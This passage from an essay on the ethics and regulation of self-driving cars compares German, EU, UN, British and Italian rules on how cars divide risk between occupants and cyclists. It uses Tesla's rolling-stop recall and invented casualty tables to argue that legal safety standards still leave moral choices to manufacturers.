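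Rule 9 is less clear about the car between the truck and the cyclist. In the invented fleet, moving each car 20 centimetres towards the truck saved five cyclists a year and killed five more occupants. Nobody picks out a victim, so this may not count as offsetting. But the Commission's best argument for general programming assumes that everyone's risk falls equally, and here the occupants' risk rises. The argument therefore does not cover the kind of choice that engineers face most often.

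Its proposals for institutions would help more with such choices. Rule 8 recommends an agency to learn from accidents, such as a federal bureau of investigation for automated transport. Rule 12 entitles the public to information about the technology and recommends that an independent body review the guidance for programming the cars. Another rule suggests that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of traffic scenarios and use it to develop standards and acceptance tests. Under such a system, a company whose cars left cyclists one metre of space would at least have to disclose that figure to an outside body.

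### What German law kept

The German parliament passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021, and a government decree added details in 2022. Together they adopted only some of the Commission's proposals.

| The Commission's proposal | German law |
|---|---|
| Avoid and reduce harm | Required by the 2021 act |
| Put human life before animals and property | The act gives human life the highest priority |
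| Make no distinction by personal features | The act forbids weighting by them when harm to human life is unavoidable |
| Do not offset victims against one another | Not in the act |
| Do not sacrifice uninvolved people | Not in the act, though the decree covers part of it |
| Set up an independent agency | The act relies on the existing Federal Motor Transport Authority |

The act neither requires nor forbids a car to kill one person to save five, so the decision falls to whoever programs the car. Perhaps legislators saw that the Commission was divided and preferred to leave the matter alone.

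The decree's addition is known as the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Under this rule, when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside it, it must not give lower priority to protecting those people.

The continuous version of the ethical knob gives an occupant's life a weight of x and an outsider's a weight of 1 − x. On a natural reading, the decree requires x to be at most 0.5. Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the occupant and going straight has a 40% chance of killing a pedestrian. With x at 0.5, the weighted risk is 0.25 for swerving and 0.20 for going straight, so the car goes straight. With x at 0.4, the weighted risks are 0.20 and 0.24, so it swerves. Both settings comply with the decree, so two manufacturers could lawfully sell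 cars that do opposite things in the same situation.

In its type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission (2022) adopted the bans on weighting by personal characteristics and on putting occupants first. It added that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should consider how vulnerable different road users are. Like the German act, the rules as adopted left open whether a car may steer towards a smaller group to save a larger one.

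### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It held two votes on the rules, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and approved the rules unanimously. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added them to a 1998 agreement.

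A car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to show this in a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or another assessor then reviews. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the manufacturer's other duties. It must:

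- run an audited system for managing safety throughout the software's life
- demonstrate that the car poses "no unreasonable risk"
- monitor and report how its cars perform after they go on sale
- equip them to record safety data

Under the 1958 agreement, the rules should take effect around 30 January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the day that period ends. This fits the January 2027 date expected by the official whom AFP interviewed, but not the Global Issues report, which gives roughly one month after the vote. The 1998 agreement has no common date, because each country decides whether to take the rules into its own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

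The provision of the January 2026 draft most relevant to dilemma cases requires a car that cannot avoid a collision to "aim to mitigate its severity", as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Few people would object to that, but it is as open to interpretation as the NSPE Board's sentence about minimising harm, and manufacturers that measure severity differently could program their cars to do opposite things. Sidley also notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements.

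The World Forum's experts deliberately chose rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a fast-changing technology, since a fixed test can go out of date and a company can tune its car to pass it. It also gives a lot of influence to the company, which writes the safety case. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, urged clear and enforceable standards instead, according to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*. The international motoring federation, in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

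Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals. A cyclist may therefore depend on an official in another country whom she cannot vote out. Her own government accepted this arrangement and could have objected to the regulation, so the official has some, rather remote, authority over her.

Some moral choices are made in definitions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that in May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car might meet, but some experts asked whether the change would require a car to respond to insects. They postponed the question until July, after the vote. A definition that included dogs could change how much a car risks its passengers' safety to avoid hitting one, and few people would think to look for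 that decision in a list of definitions.

### A minister in London and a *controllore* in Italy

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about who decides. The transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles after consulting organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety, and Parliament can reject it. The principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies whose report led to the Act, treated how safe is safe enough as a political question for ministers.

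This fits Estlund's argument quite well. Engineers can estimate how often a car will hit someone, but an elected politician takes responsibility for saying whether that rate is acceptable. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm rather than to assign blame, much as the German Commission had wanted. But it contains no rule for dividing risk between cyclists and occupants. A minister could put one into the statement, though "careful and competent" is vague enough to make it easy to leave out.

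Italy's government approved a draft reform of its road code on 13 October 2026. According to an opinion column in Giornale di Brescia, *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, the draft defines automated and fully automated vehicles and creates a *controllore*, a person who must intervene in emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle on the road even while it drives itself. In Britain, by contrast, someone in the driver's seat of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives while its self-driving feature is on, and the company behind the feature answers to the regulator.

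In his column, Marco Tedoldi distinguishes between deciding who answers for an accident and deciding who may choose the car's principles beforehand. The Italian draft, as he describes it, does the former. This could be unfair to the *controllore*, who may have to answer for a lane position that someone at the company chose years earlier. If the car gives a cyclist too little room and hits her within half a second, a duty to intervene in emergencies will not help her or the *controllore*.

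### How assertively a car drives

These rules leave companies to decide much about how a car treats other road users in everyday traffic, as well as what it does in emergencies. At a junction, a car that always waits for a large gap will hold up everyone behind it, while one that takes small gaps makes other people brake. The UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance to make clear that a car may still join a motorway or wait to turn even if others have to adjust their speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). That is sensible, but it leaves the manufacturer to decide how much others should have to adjust.

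In 2021, for example, Tesla gave drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" software a choice of profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. On the Assertive profile the car followed more closely, changed lanes more often and might roll through stop signs. The software let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. American regulators objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and switched the rolling stops off. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries they had caused.

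The regulators could act because a rolling stop plainly breaks traffic law. The recall did not address the closer following or the more frequent lane changes, for which the law gives no precise figure. These cars had a human driver who was supposed to supervise them, so the UN rules would not have covered them. But a driverless taxi also needs a following distance, and its operator sets that distance without asking the passenger.

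A longer gap gives a car more room to brake but reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 100 km/h, a two-second gap is about 56 metres and a 1.5-second gap is about 42. If every car is 5 metres long, a full lane carries about 1,650 cars an hour with the longer gap and about 2,140 with the shorter one. A careful driver might defend either gap, so the manufacturer cannot use the competent-driver standard to choose between them.

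### Whether a legal standard removes the choice

For some settings, the law leaves a company no moral choice. A programmer in Germany does not have to decide whether to protect the young before the old, because the law forbids it. An engineer might say that ethics is the legislature's business in general, and that a company has no moral choice left once its car meets the legal standard, but this claim is much weaker for a general standard of safety.

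Suppose that if everyone in a region drove competently and carefully, crashes would kill 70 car occupants and 30 cyclists a year (these figures are invented). A manufacturer could replace all these drivers with any of three programs.

| | Occupants killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent human drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Program 1 | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Program 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
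| Program 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If the standard applies to total deaths, all three programs pass easily, although Program 1 kills more cyclists than human drivers would. A regulator could prevent this by requiring each group to be at least as safe as with human drivers. The UN text may support this requirement, since Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes it as ruling out unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Programs 2 and 3 would both pass this stricter test and kill the same number of people, so the manufacturer would still have to choose between ten more cyclist deaths and ten more occupant deaths.

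Legislators could keep adding requirements until only one program met them all. They could fix the weight given to a cyclist's life, the following distance and the room to leave when overtaking. The moral choice would remain, but it would belong to people with a much better claim to make it. Engineers would still have to interpret the requirements in cases the legislators had not foreseen, and notice when a lawful setting was doing harm.

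Fixing the weights by law is also difficult because the newest cars may contain no single number that corresponds to each weight. Japan raised a related problem in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026). When one AI model does all the driving, outsiders can see little of how it makes decisions and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed examining whether such systems need their own requirements.

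A government could regulate the results instead. Manufacturers will have to monitor and report on their cars under the UN rules anyway, so a regulator could ask them to break down injuries by occupants, cyclists and pedestrians, and could set a limit for each group. Without understanding the network, the regulator could see that a company's cars were driving like Program 2, but it would have to say whether it preferred Program 3.
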